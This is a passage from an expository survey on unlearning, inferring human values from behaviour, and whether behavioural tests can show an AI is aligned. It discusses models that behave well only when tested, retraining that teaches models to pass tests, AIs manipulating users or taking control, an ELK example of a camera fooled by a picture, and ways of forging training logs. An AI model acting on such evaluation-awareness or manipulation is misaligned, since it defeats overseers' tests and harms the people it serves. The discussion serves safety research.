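In experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model trained to forget a set of news articles gave the wrong year for a party, 2004, while a probe on one of its later layers produced the right one, 2005. The probes had been trained on other questions from the forgotten material, so some of their correct answers may come from that training. Tests that retrain the model have the same problem. One unlearning method cut a model's score for reproducing the articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3, and a little further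 training on a small part of the forgotten text raised it to 41.5. The researchers' method, which trains the model to defeat such probes, limited the rise to 26.8. But the extra training supplied some of the missing text, so the rise doesn't measure exactly how much the model had kept.

Compression gives cleaner evidence because it supplies no data. Developers often compress a model before release by rounding each parameter to one of 16 levels, so that it can be stored in 4 bits. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that this rounding partly reverses some kinds of unlearning. In a Llama model, the smallest gap between two levels is about 0.0008, and the changes made by unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller. Most parameters therefore round to the same level as before the unlearning.

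After compression, accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions rose by up to 5 to 7 percentage points, and earlier work that Sadhu and colleagues cite reported recovery of up to 83% on other tests. The compressed model is computed from the unlearned one alone, so by the data-processing inequality the recovered knowledge must already have been in the unlearned model. To prevent this recovery, Sadhu and colleagues change only about 3% of the parameters, but by enough that the changes survive the rounding. With their method, accuracy fell by a further 4 points after compression. This stops compression from recovering the knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the model no longer contains it.

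### Comparing the old model with the new one

Even exact unlearning can expose the deleted record to someone who has seen both models. In the salary example, the first average says little about Bob. But once the company also publishes the average of the other 99, anyone can calculate his salary:

100 × $50,000 − 99 × $49,500 = $99,500

The new average still meets the standard, because it depends only on the other 99 salaries. Comparing it with the old average reveals Bob's salary, and nobody could have made that comparison if Bob hadn't asked for deletion. If the old model was trained with differential privacy, comparing it with the new model can't reveal more about his record than the old model's epsilon allows, since the new model doesn't depend on that record.

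*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier attacks that identified or partly reconstructed records a model had unlearned. It shows that a deletion can also expose people who didn't ask for one. When an image classifier unlearns some of its training images, its confidence about the remaining ones stays fairly stable, while its confidence about images it has never seen shifts more. A customer who requests a deletion can therefore query the model before and after, and guess more accurately whether someone else's image was in the training data.

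### Can a company prove that it deleted something?

Suppose a company says that it has retrained its model without Bob's record. An inspector can sometimes show that this is false. For example, if the model recites a random 20-digit code that appeared only in Bob's record, the inspector can point out that a model trained without the record would almost never do so. But as Thudi and colleagues argue, the inspector can't confirm the deletion by examining the parameters, because different data can produce the same model, just as an average of $50,000 could come from a group with Bob in it or from one without him.

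Thudi and colleagues show that a company could forge a complete training log that omits Bob's record and still passes when an inspector repeats each step and checks the result. A batch affects a training step only through its average gradient, and another batch may have nearly the same average. The company keeps the old model and searches for a substitute for every batch that contained Bob's record. The forged log then describes a training run that never used the record but leads to the same parameters, within some margin of error. They prove that with large enough batches drawn from the same source, a suitable substitute almost certainly exists for any margin above zero. They conclude that a company can at most prove which procedure it carried out.

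Later work disputes how practical this is. Teodora Baluta and colleagues argued that inspectors should accept no error, since a computer repeating the same operations gets the same result, and proved that existing forgeries can't meet that standard. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that the original hardware is often unavailable and that other hardware rounds slightly differently. They measured these harmless differences and found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector with the full log could detect such forgeries. They suspect, but haven't proved, that finding a perfect forgery is computationally infeasible even for simple models.

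*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows that, for several kinds of models, the share of possible data points that could replace a given one shrinks rapidly as the inspector allows less error, especially when each data point consists of many numbers. The paper infers that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. That rarity makes an accidental match very unlikely, but a forger can search for one deliberately. A set of 50,000 ordinary images contains about 10^312 different batches of 100, and a clever search might find a good substitute among them even if such substitutes are rare. The defence against forged logs therefore rests at best on the computational difficulty of that search, which a more capable forger might overcome.

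Thudi and colleagues suggest making the unlearning procedure itself verifiable. *zkUnlearner* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the data. It also defends against two known ways of forging batches. A company could still use such a proof to show that it ran the agreed procedure on the data it had committed to, while keeping a copy of the old model on another server.

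## Can human values be inferred from human behaviour?

Developers use filtering, private training and unlearning to keep an AI system from learning some things, but they want it to learn human values. A system that acts for people has to know what they want, which is hard to write down completely. Behaviour is an obvious source of evidence, because there is so much of it and people act at least partly on what they want.

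Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to use this evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent wants, and the software searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented methods that start with the behaviour and look for a reward function that explains it. Economists have worked on almost the same problem since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions. It also describes what may be the largest application so far, in which Google researchers estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

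Software could learn to copy people directly from their behaviour, without a reward function. A reward function would let it do more, such as act sensibly in situations nobody has demonstrated, or do a task better than the people it learned from. For these uses, a reward function that merely fits the behaviour may not be enough.

### Reward functions that fit the same choices

A reward function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour. To someone who gains nothing from any action, every action is as good as every other, so nothing they do counts against the hypothesis. Ng and Russell's condition for behaviour to be optimal shows this algebraically:

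(*P* − *Q*)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward for each situation, *P* gives the chances of moving from one situation to another under the observed behaviour, and *Q* gives those chances under some other action. *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. The product (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* adds up the future rewards from each situation, so the condition means that no other action leads to a better future. If *R* is zero, the left-hand side is zero, so the condition always holds.

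Ng and Russell therefore added their own criteria for choosing a reward function. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they favoured reward functions under which the observed action is much better than the next best, and those that reward only a few situations. These criteria select a reward function, but the behaviour does not support that choice over the others.

No method, however clever, can reliably tell from behaviour alone that a person has zero reward, meaning that they are indifferent between all outcomes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that an indifferent person may happen to act exactly like someone with strong preferences. A method that always recognised the indifferent person would therefore misjudge the other one.

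Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward only changes the units, and adding the same number of points to every step gives the person the same extra points whatever they do. Neither change affects what a rational person does in any environment.

Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is less obvious. Suppose Maya walks from home to a park. Turning left takes her through the high street and costs 3 points of effort, while turning right takes her along a canal and costs 2, so she turns right. Now add a bonus of 5 points for entering the high street and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. Anyone who walks through gets both, so turning left still costs 3 points overall and Maya still turns right. One can assign such a number, called a potential, to every place. Each move then earns the potential of the new place minus that of the old one, and on any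 route everything cancels except the start and the end. (With discounting, the new place's potential has to be multiplied by γ.)

These extra points are harmless as long as they depend on where Maya actually goes. But an analyst who has seen only one environment may attach them to her actions instead, with 5 points for turning left at home and −5 for walking on from the high street. This fits her behaviour just as well. Suppose roadworks then divert people who turn left around the high street, at no extra effort. Turning left still earns the bonus but no longer leads to the penalty, so the analyst wrongly predicts that Maya will turn left. Rawat and Rust give a more dangerous example, a self-driving car that learned its reward function from city traffic and fails on country roads.

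*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates the size of this ambiguity for people who are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. How often they choose an option shows how strongly they prefer it. In the standard model, someone who values one option a unit more than another picks it 73% of the time. A reward of zero for every option therefore no longer fits all behaviour, because it predicts purely random choices.

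Suppose a person faces 10 situations with 4 possible actions in each. Their reward function consists of 40 numbers, one for each action in each situation. The probabilities of the four actions in a situation add up to 1, so the person's behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, and 10 remain free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values of the total future reward the person expects from each situation, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the behaviour. An observer who sees someone in only one environment therefore can't separate what the person enjoys now from what they hope to gain later.

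### Watching a rational person in many environments

As with causes and effects, experiments can settle what passive observation leaves open. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, offers a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the journey. By moving the walls, an experimenter can find out whether the agent values *y*, and how many extra steps to *x* would make it choose *y* instead.

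An experimenter with full control over the environment can infer how much a person values each of 1,024 situations in about 27 rounds of choices. The experimenter first pairs off the situations and lets the person choose one from each pair, as in a knockout tournament. Ten rounds find the best situation and ten more find the worst. The person then chooses between each remaining situation and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the person is indifferent between soup for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best situation, soup lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best. Each round of gambles halves the uncertainty about every situation's value, so about seven rounds determine each value to within 1%. The choices then leave open only the scale's units and starting point, and the possibility that the reward function is zero everywhere.

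Cao and colleagues show that observing noisily rational people in two environments is usually enough to identify their reward function except for an added constant, if the environments differ sufficiently in what each action leads to. Observing two people who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates can also be enough for this. The scale of the reward function is determined because the model assumes a known amount of noise. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), known rewards for each task fix the scale instead.

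No experimenter can redesign a person's whole life in this way, but the obstacle is practical. In principle, an observer can infer what a rational person wants by watching them act in enough different environments, provided the observer knows how that person turns wants into actions.

### Wants and mistakes

Suppose Sam chooses cake over salad for lunch twenty days in a row. If Sam is noisily rational, each choice is 2.7 times as likely if he values cake one unit more than salad as if he values salad one unit more than cake. After twenty days, the likelihood ratio is about 485 million. But Sam may value salad more and give in to temptation every time. In that case, a model that assumes he is noisily rational will assign more probability to the wrong answer with each lunch.

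The model can include temptation. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This requires knowing which biases to allow for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. An AI has to infer both from behaviour alone. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, they assume the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

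Any reward function then fits, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. Here are five accounts of Sam:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What Sam wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Picks cake regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Adds 2 points for sweetness, then picks the higher total | 0 | 1 | Salad |
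| Reverses all rewards, adds 2 points for sweetness, then picks the higher total | 0 | −1 | Cake |

All five predict cake every day. Observing Sam in other environments doesn't help the way it did with a rational person. Suppose he chooses salad whenever he orders a day ahead. This fits the idea that he wants salad but can't resist cake when he sees it. It also fits a planner that picks the higher reward, if cake earns the point at the table and salad earns it when Sam orders ahead. In general, one can account for everything Sam does without any mistakes on his part, by giving a point to whatever he does in each situation and nothing to the alternatives.

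### Why simplicity may not help

Accounts like these look contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler hypotheses to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function. Each additional bit of length halves the account's prior probability.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Sam's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit him also reproduce his behaviour, given a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so together they can't be much shorter than a million bits. But three degenerate pairs are hardly any longer. In the first, the planner ignores the reward function and runs the million-bit program. In the second, the reward function gives a point for whatever that program does, and the planner picks the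 action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the reward function takes away a point for whatever the program does, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so according to this pair Sam always does what he least wants.

The same reversal applies to the account most people would consider realistic, in which Sam wants health and friendship but is sometimes lazy or tempted. In the reversed account, he wants illness and loneliness but acts as if he wanted the opposite, with the same lapses. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, and the reversed one needs only two extra minus signs.

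Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the realistic account is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each of Sam's choices falls short of what he wants. For instance, people offer different amounts for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details and count them as errors.

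What counts as an error also depends on who is judging. In experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A realistic account of Sam therefore also contains information about the judge.

### How badly could an AI go wrong?

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If no reward function can be ruled out, then for every strategy there is some reward function under which its regret (how far its reward falls short of the best possible) is at least half the maximum.

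Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and an AI has to serve Sam either cake or salad. If he values his favourite at 1 and the other at −1, serving the wrong one costs 2 points, the largest possible loss. An AI that tosses a fair coin loses 1 point on average, whichever he prefers, and no strategy can guarantee less. The general proof compares a reward function with its reverse, under which the worst strategy becomes the best. The two regrets of any strategy are then:

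(best − actual) + (actual − worst) = best − worst

At least one of them must be at least half of the total. This is a worst case, and an AI wouldn't necessarily do so badly. But if the AI considers a reward function and its reverse equally likely, its expected reward is zero whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their argument to the philosopher David Hume, who held that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In terms of probability, the missing assumption is a prior over planners. To calculate how likely Sam's lunches are if he wants salad, you need to know how often people who want salad eat cake. Without that, there is no likelihood ratio between "wants salad" and "wants cake".

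The analogy with Hume is imperfect. What Sam wants may be an ordinary fact about him, perhaps a feature of his brain, whether or not anyone ought to respect it. Data other than his behaviour might then reveal it. But if calling a choice a mistake is partly a value judgement, no amount of information about Sam alone can settle what he really wants.

### Does the argument depend on how we measure simplicity?

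A program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the realistic account of Sam, and Occam's razor would then favour that account. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. They admit that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Still, the inventor would have to know Sam's values already, so using the language to infer them would assume the answer.

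A larger gap in the argument is that the proof shows only that the degenerate accounts are within some fixed number of bits of the shortest account. If that number were 20 and the realistic account were the shortest, a simplicity prior could make the realistic account a million times more probable than each degenerate one, and Occam's razor would then work well.

The conclusion therefore also depends on the realistic account being much longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture with mostly qualitative support. This is plausible because a degenerate account doesn't have to specify which choices are mistakes, but nobody has measured the difference in length.

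The two minus signs may also make the reversed account somewhat less probable. This preference comes from the language and not from Sam, so if it were wrong, no observation of his behaviour could correct it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Choosing the simplest reward function gives one that assigns zero reward to everything, and choosing the simplest planner means the reward function has to describe all of Sam's behaviour. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate accounts either, if the planner can read the code that calculates the rewards.

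### Speech, brains and shared judgements

Sam's telling us that he wants salad doesn't settle the question by itself, because speech is also behaviour. An AI that knows what Sam would do in every situation also knows what he would say, and the degenerate accounts reproduce his words as well as his choice of lunch. To use his words as evidence, we have to assume that people mostly tell the truth about what they want, since a Sam who always picks the lower reward might say the opposite of what he wants.

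Data from inside Sam's head would add something new, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house that only one possible pair of cards can beat. Her opponent has been playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his manner that he holds the winning pair. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour.

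This works only if we know what the program's variables represent, and a brain's variables aren't labelled. Experiments could show which brain activity responds to cards and which to faces. But suppose one circuit drives Sam towards cake and another makes him regret eating it. We can't tell from the measurements whether the first circuit is part of what he wants or a flaw in how he pursues it.

People nevertheless constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree. Since the argument applies to human reasoners too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

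An AI can learn how people make such judgements by observing them, as it can learn any other pattern in their behaviour, but someone still has to decide that the judgements are good evidence of what people want. With that assumption, much of the rest is an ordinary prediction problem. The assumption doesn't settle whose judgements to use when people disagree, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

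A strong assumption about the reward function can also make the planner identifiable. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis which assumes that servers want only to win the game. Using this assumption and some restrictions on what the players may believe, the researchers could infer the players' beliefs about where to serve. They attributed poor choices to mistaken beliefs. The assumption is convincing in tennis because the rules define winning, but few other activities have such a rule.

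### What is an ambiguous reward function good for?

An AI may not need to know the exact reward function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes a milder requirement, proposed by Skalse and colleagues in 2023, that all the reward functions that fit the data be equivalent for the intended use. It then makes no practical difference which one is correct, just as Eve can tell whether two secrets match without knowing either.

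Observed behaviour can still be enough for imitation, even when it doesn't reveal a person's values. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave a method for this. Suppose a driver cares about travel time and hard braking, but nobody knows how much weight each has. If a program's trips match the driver's in average time and average number of hard stops, the program earns the same average reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng could therefore guarantee performance close to the expert's even if their method never found the expert's reward function.

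The comparison of averages holds whatever the planner is, even if the driver isn't rational. But the program also copies the driver's mistakes, because it can't distinguish the habits the driver would like to lose from the others.

Imitation can also fail when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust mention a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk by imitation and failed completely after two of its legs were disabled. The robot found a new way to crawl when it used a method that separates the reward function from the environment.

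Some predictions about behaviour in a changed environment are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour, while others depend on extra assumptions, which can be tested. Rawat and Rust cite an economic model that was estimated only from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment changed behaviour in the treatment group. Such success supports the model as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the reward function is right, because reversing both the planner and the reward function would give the same prediction.

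*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) determines how much ambiguity about the reward function remains under the most common models of behaviour. It also gives exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward function is wrong.

When the remaining reward functions disagree about what to do, Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose some assumption about Sam's planner has narrowed the possibilities to two:

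| Lunch | Value if Sam mainly wants taste | Value if Sam mainly wants health | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Salad | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Soup | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Most existing methods pick one reward function that fits the data and treat it as correct, so an AI using them would serve cake or salad and risk losing 10 points. The robust choice is soup, which loses at most 4. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. Like the bounds on a drug's effect, it shows how much can be inferred from the data without a further assumption. If 4 points is too much to risk, the AI needs more information about Sam before it acts.

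If the aim is to report a reward function rather than choose a lunch, the most robust answer may be one that doesn't fit the data. For example, if the data show that soup is worth either 0 or 10, reporting 5 limits the error to 5, while reporting 0 or 10 risks an error of 10.

The robust approach's guarantee holds only if the set of reward functions it starts with includes the true one. But if the set includes every possible reward function, as it does when nothing is known about the planner, the largest possible loss is at least half the maximum, by Everitt's result.

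### What would a more capable AI still be unable to infer?

Greater intelligence doesn't resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward function, because the AI in the argument already has perfect knowledge of behaviour and no limit on its computing power. Without an assumption about planners or reward functions, even an ideal reasoner can't infer what a person wants from behaviour alone. This conclusion doesn't depend on a measure of simplicity, so the doubts about programming languages don't affect it. Those doubts concern only whether a general preference for simplicity could supply the missing assumption.

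If people supply an assumption, a more capable AI could still use it to detect subtler biases, notice when someone's words and actions conflict, and work out which open questions about the person's wants would change its decision. To choose Sam's lunch, it might only need to know whether he endorses his craving for cake. It could ask him, but it would have to assume that his answer is sincere.

Greater capability also makes one problem worse, because an AI that acts on people can change the behaviour it learns from. Suppose an app shows Sam advertisements until he orders cake every day. He may now want cake every day, or he may want what he always wanted and the app has overridden his judgement. His new behaviour fits both hypotheses equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI may choose to manipulate someone even if it thinks the manipulation probably won't change what they want,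 if the changed wants would be very easy to satisfy and pursuing them would do little harm to the original ones.

An AI with the right reward function could also have a reason to take control. If Sam really wants to be healthy but often chooses badly, forcing him to choose well would earn more reward than leaving him alone. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet account for self-determination. Sam may want to make his own choices, including bad ones, but an AI can't infer how much that matters to him from his lunches alone.

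## Can tests of a model's behaviour show that it is aligned?

An AI can't infer what Sam wants just from watching what he eats for lunch, and a developer faces a similar problem in inferring what an AI system wants from its behaviour. But the developer can use tests to answer the more modest question of how often the system will misbehave, within limits that anyone can calculate.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

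Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 randomly drawn inputs and finds no failures. If the model failed on 0.1% of such inputs, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure would raise that upper limit to about 0.16%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

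This calculation uses no facts about how the model works, so it holds equally for a spam filter and for a superintelligent system that is trying to deceive its developers. It requires that the inputs are independent random draws, that the model stays the same throughout, and that somebody notices every failure. Even then, 0.1% may not be low enough, because a model that has a million conversations a day could still fail in a thousand of them.

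### From tests to use

The limit covers only inputs of the kind the developer tested, and real users send different ones. Let *F* be the set of inputs on which the model fails. The failure rate in tests is the probability that a test input belongs to *F*, and the failure rate in use is the same probability for a real input. No set can differ in probability by more than the total variation distance between the two kinds of input, so whatever *F* is:

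failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + total variation distance

Like the inequality for differential privacy, this holds even if the model makes random choices. For example, if the distance is 2% and the model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate in use is at most 2.1%, again with 95% confidence.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's ability, because *F* can be any set. A more capable model may be better at detecting that it is in a test, but it can only do so from the input. If the distance is 2% and tests and real use are equally likely, no model can tell them apart correctly more than 51% of the time. In the worst case, a model fails on exactly those inputs that are more common in use than in tests, and the two failure rates differ by the full distance. The guarantee holds only if "input" includes everything that can affect the model's behaviour, such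 as the date, its memory of earlier conversations and the results of its web searches.

Small differences between tests and real use add up over long interactions. Suppose a phrase occurs in 51% of the testers' messages and 50% of real ones, independently in each message. As with the coin that gives heads 51% of the time, the distance grows from 1% for a single message to 8% for a conversation of 100 messages and 68% for a project with 10,000. The developer also has to count each whole project as one trial, so running 3,000 trials becomes very expensive.

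A model that can act may increase the distance through its own actions. If it sends a small payment and checks whether the money arrives, it may find out at once that the bank is a simulation. The bound must then use the largest distance that any way of acting could produce, which may be close to 100% for a model with internet access.

Another reason the distance is hard to keep small is that developers can't safely test some of the situations they worry about most. If 2% of real inputs are of a kind that never occurs in tests, the distance is at least 2%.

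There is also no general way to measure the distance between conversations in tests and in use. Almost every long conversation is unique, so developers can't compare how often each one occurs in the two settings. They can train a classifier to tell the two apart, and if it is right 60% of the time, the distance is at least 20%. But a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, since a more capable model might find a clue that the classifier missed. The bound holds for every model, but developers usually can't calculate it because they don't know the distance.

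Testers can avoid the problem of a model behaving differently when tested by recording real interactions and later inspecting 3,000 of them, chosen at random. The model can't treat those interactions differently, because they haven't been chosen when it acts. Testers can then estimate an upper limit on the failure rate for the recorded period, but any failures will already have happened, and next month's inputs may be different.

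### Hypotheses that pass the same tests

A model with a low failure rate isn't necessarily aligned, because alignment also depends on what the model would do in situations that haven't come up. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks whether tests can identify alignment in this sense.

Any test of a model covers only a finite set of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. A hypothesis about the model's alignment specifies how it would respond in every possible history. The test can verify a hypothesis if no other hypothesis gives the same distribution of test results. This condition is Koopmans's definition of identifiability. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested. The signal can be as simple as a prompt's formatting, and the model need not understand what the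 signal means.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The test covers a finite set of histories.
- Some of the hypotheses allow behaviour to depend on such a signal.
- Two hypotheses agree on every tested history and differ on some untested one.

The test therefore can't distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the model's responses. Both hypotheses give the same response probabilities throughout the test, so the likelihood ratio is always 1.

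The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the set of hypotheses is rich enough to contain such a pair. If the only possibilities were that the model always lies or never lies, one question with a known answer would show which was true. Santos-Grueiro defends the assumption by pointing out that finite observations don't determine behaviour elsewhere unless something else constrains it. The proof doesn't need the assumption about signals, because any two hypotheses that agree throughout the test are indistinguishable, whatever makes them differ elsewhere.

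A simulation in the paper shows how large the difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the bridge, while in use they are there only half the time. One agent always takes the safe path, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs of each kind, the results were:

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
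|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

If the layouts are otherwise alike, the distance between tests and use is 50%, so the test-to-use bound allows a failure rate of up to about 50%. The second agent comes close to this limit. Santos-Grueiro programmed both agents, so the simulation doesn't show how often training would produce either one. A demonstration with a real language model likewise shows only that such conditional behaviour is possible.

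Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit from the data-processing inequality, which implies that the model's action can't contain more information about whether it is in a test than its input does. If test and use are equally likely, the model's behaviour in the two differs by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the input's information about which one it is in, measured with natural logarithms. If the input holds 0.029 bits, as Alice's output did with the 60/40 coin, the limit is 20 percentage points. For this limit to be 0.1 points or lower, the input must hold less than a millionth of a bit.

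### Is this only the problem of induction?

Hume also argued that no number of past observations logically guarantees the next one. A bridge that has carried 3,000 lorries may collapse under another, but nobody concludes that testing bridges is pointless. The proof of Santos-Grueiro's theorem uses only the fact that two hypotheses agree on everything tested, so the theorem applies to the bridge too, and its mathematics adds little to Hume's argument.

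Santos-Grueiro replies that in ordinary statistics the data don't depend on the method of inference, whereas a test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Collecting more data of the same kind then doesn't help. This possibility is a good reason to worry more about AI models than about bridges, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. The way bridges are built doesn't favour those that stand only during inspections, but products that have to pass a test are sometimes made to behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

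How much a clean record should reassure a developer therefore depends on how likely training is to produce each kind of model. Suppose that 90% of models trained in a certain way are aligned, 9% misbehave openly, and 1% misbehave only outside tests. A clean record rules out the models that misbehave openly and raises the probability of alignment to 98.9%. But the odds between the aligned models and those that misbehave only outside tests remain 90 to 1, however many tests the developer runs.

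Developers usually retrain a model that fails and then test it again, which can worsen these odds. If retraining aligned half of the openly misbehaving models and taught the other half to behave well only in tests, every model would eventually pass. The probability that a passing model is aligned would then be 94.5%, or odds of about 17 to 1, though the test results would look the same as before.

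The test-to-use bound limits the practical importance of the theorem. If two hypotheses agree in every tested situation, and untested situations make up 0.1% of real use, the failure rates they predict can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is reassuring for a model that writes advertisements, but less so if the 0.1% includes a chance to disable the company's security, or if the model behaves well only until a certain date and every test takes place before then.

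### Predicting an agent from its world model

We have to rule out some hypotheses by assumption to say anything about untested situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much we can predict under a natural assumption. They suppose that an AI system behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and always chose the decision with the highest expected payoff according to that model. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it. The observers know these effects and what counts as a payoff, but not the rest of the system's world model.

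Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. The observed results are:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Abnormal blood pressure | 60% | 33% | 33% |

The AI now has to treat patients who also take another drug, which gives all of them normal blood pressure and has no other effect. B looks like the obvious choice, and in one world model that fits the table it is better, because 80% of these patients would recover with B and 20% with A. But in another model that also fits the table, 40% would recover with B and 80% with A. The table doesn't determine which of these models the AI has learned, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

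The same reasoning as for the imaginary drug limits the AI's choice. The additional drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already normal. Those among them who recover make up 20% of all patients with A and 40% with B. The other 60% might all recover or all die. The AI may therefore expect a recovery rate anywhere from 20% to 80% with A and from 40% to 100% with B, which puts B's advantage between −40 and +80 percentage points.

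Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can rule out a decision. In this example, they can be sure that the AI won't choose A if:

P(normal and recovers with B) > P(normal and recovers with A) + P(abnormal)

Here the left side is 40% and the right side is 80%, so A remains possible. If 80% of patients had normal blood pressure and the recovery rates were the same, the left side would be 80% and the right side 60%. B would then be the better decision in every world model that fits the data. When no such inequality holds for a decision, that decision is the best one in some world model that fits the data.

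Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range. Weaker assumptions about it widen the range:

| What the observers assume | B's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The AI knows the observed results exactly and wants patients to recover | −40 to +80 |
| Its beliefs about the results may be off by a total variation distance of 0.1 | −55 to +88 |
| It wants something that occurs in at least 90% of recoveries | −64 to +82 |
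| It may want anything | −100 to +100 |

The last row matters most for alignment. Assuming that the AI is competent can make it partly predictable, but only if the observers already know roughly what its goals are, which is what an alignment test was supposed to find out. The range is also −100 to +100 if the observers know that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but not how.

Even when the AI's goal is known, some of its beliefs can't be determined from its behaviour. One common definition calls a decision fair if the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, such as the other sex. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour never reveals whether the AI believes its decisions are fair in this sense. Whatever results are observed, the AI may expect no difference in how the person would have fared, and the differences it might expect always span a range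 of 100 points.

### Answers that nobody can check

Every limit so far assumes that testers notice every failure. If they miss some, 3,000 clean trials limit only the rate of failures they would notice. One remedy is to ask the AI, which may have information about its actions that the testers lack. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI to answer such questions honestly.

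"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People look at the forecasts and approve the plans that seem to end well. Some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of those might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to represent the trick somehow to forecast the picture correctly.

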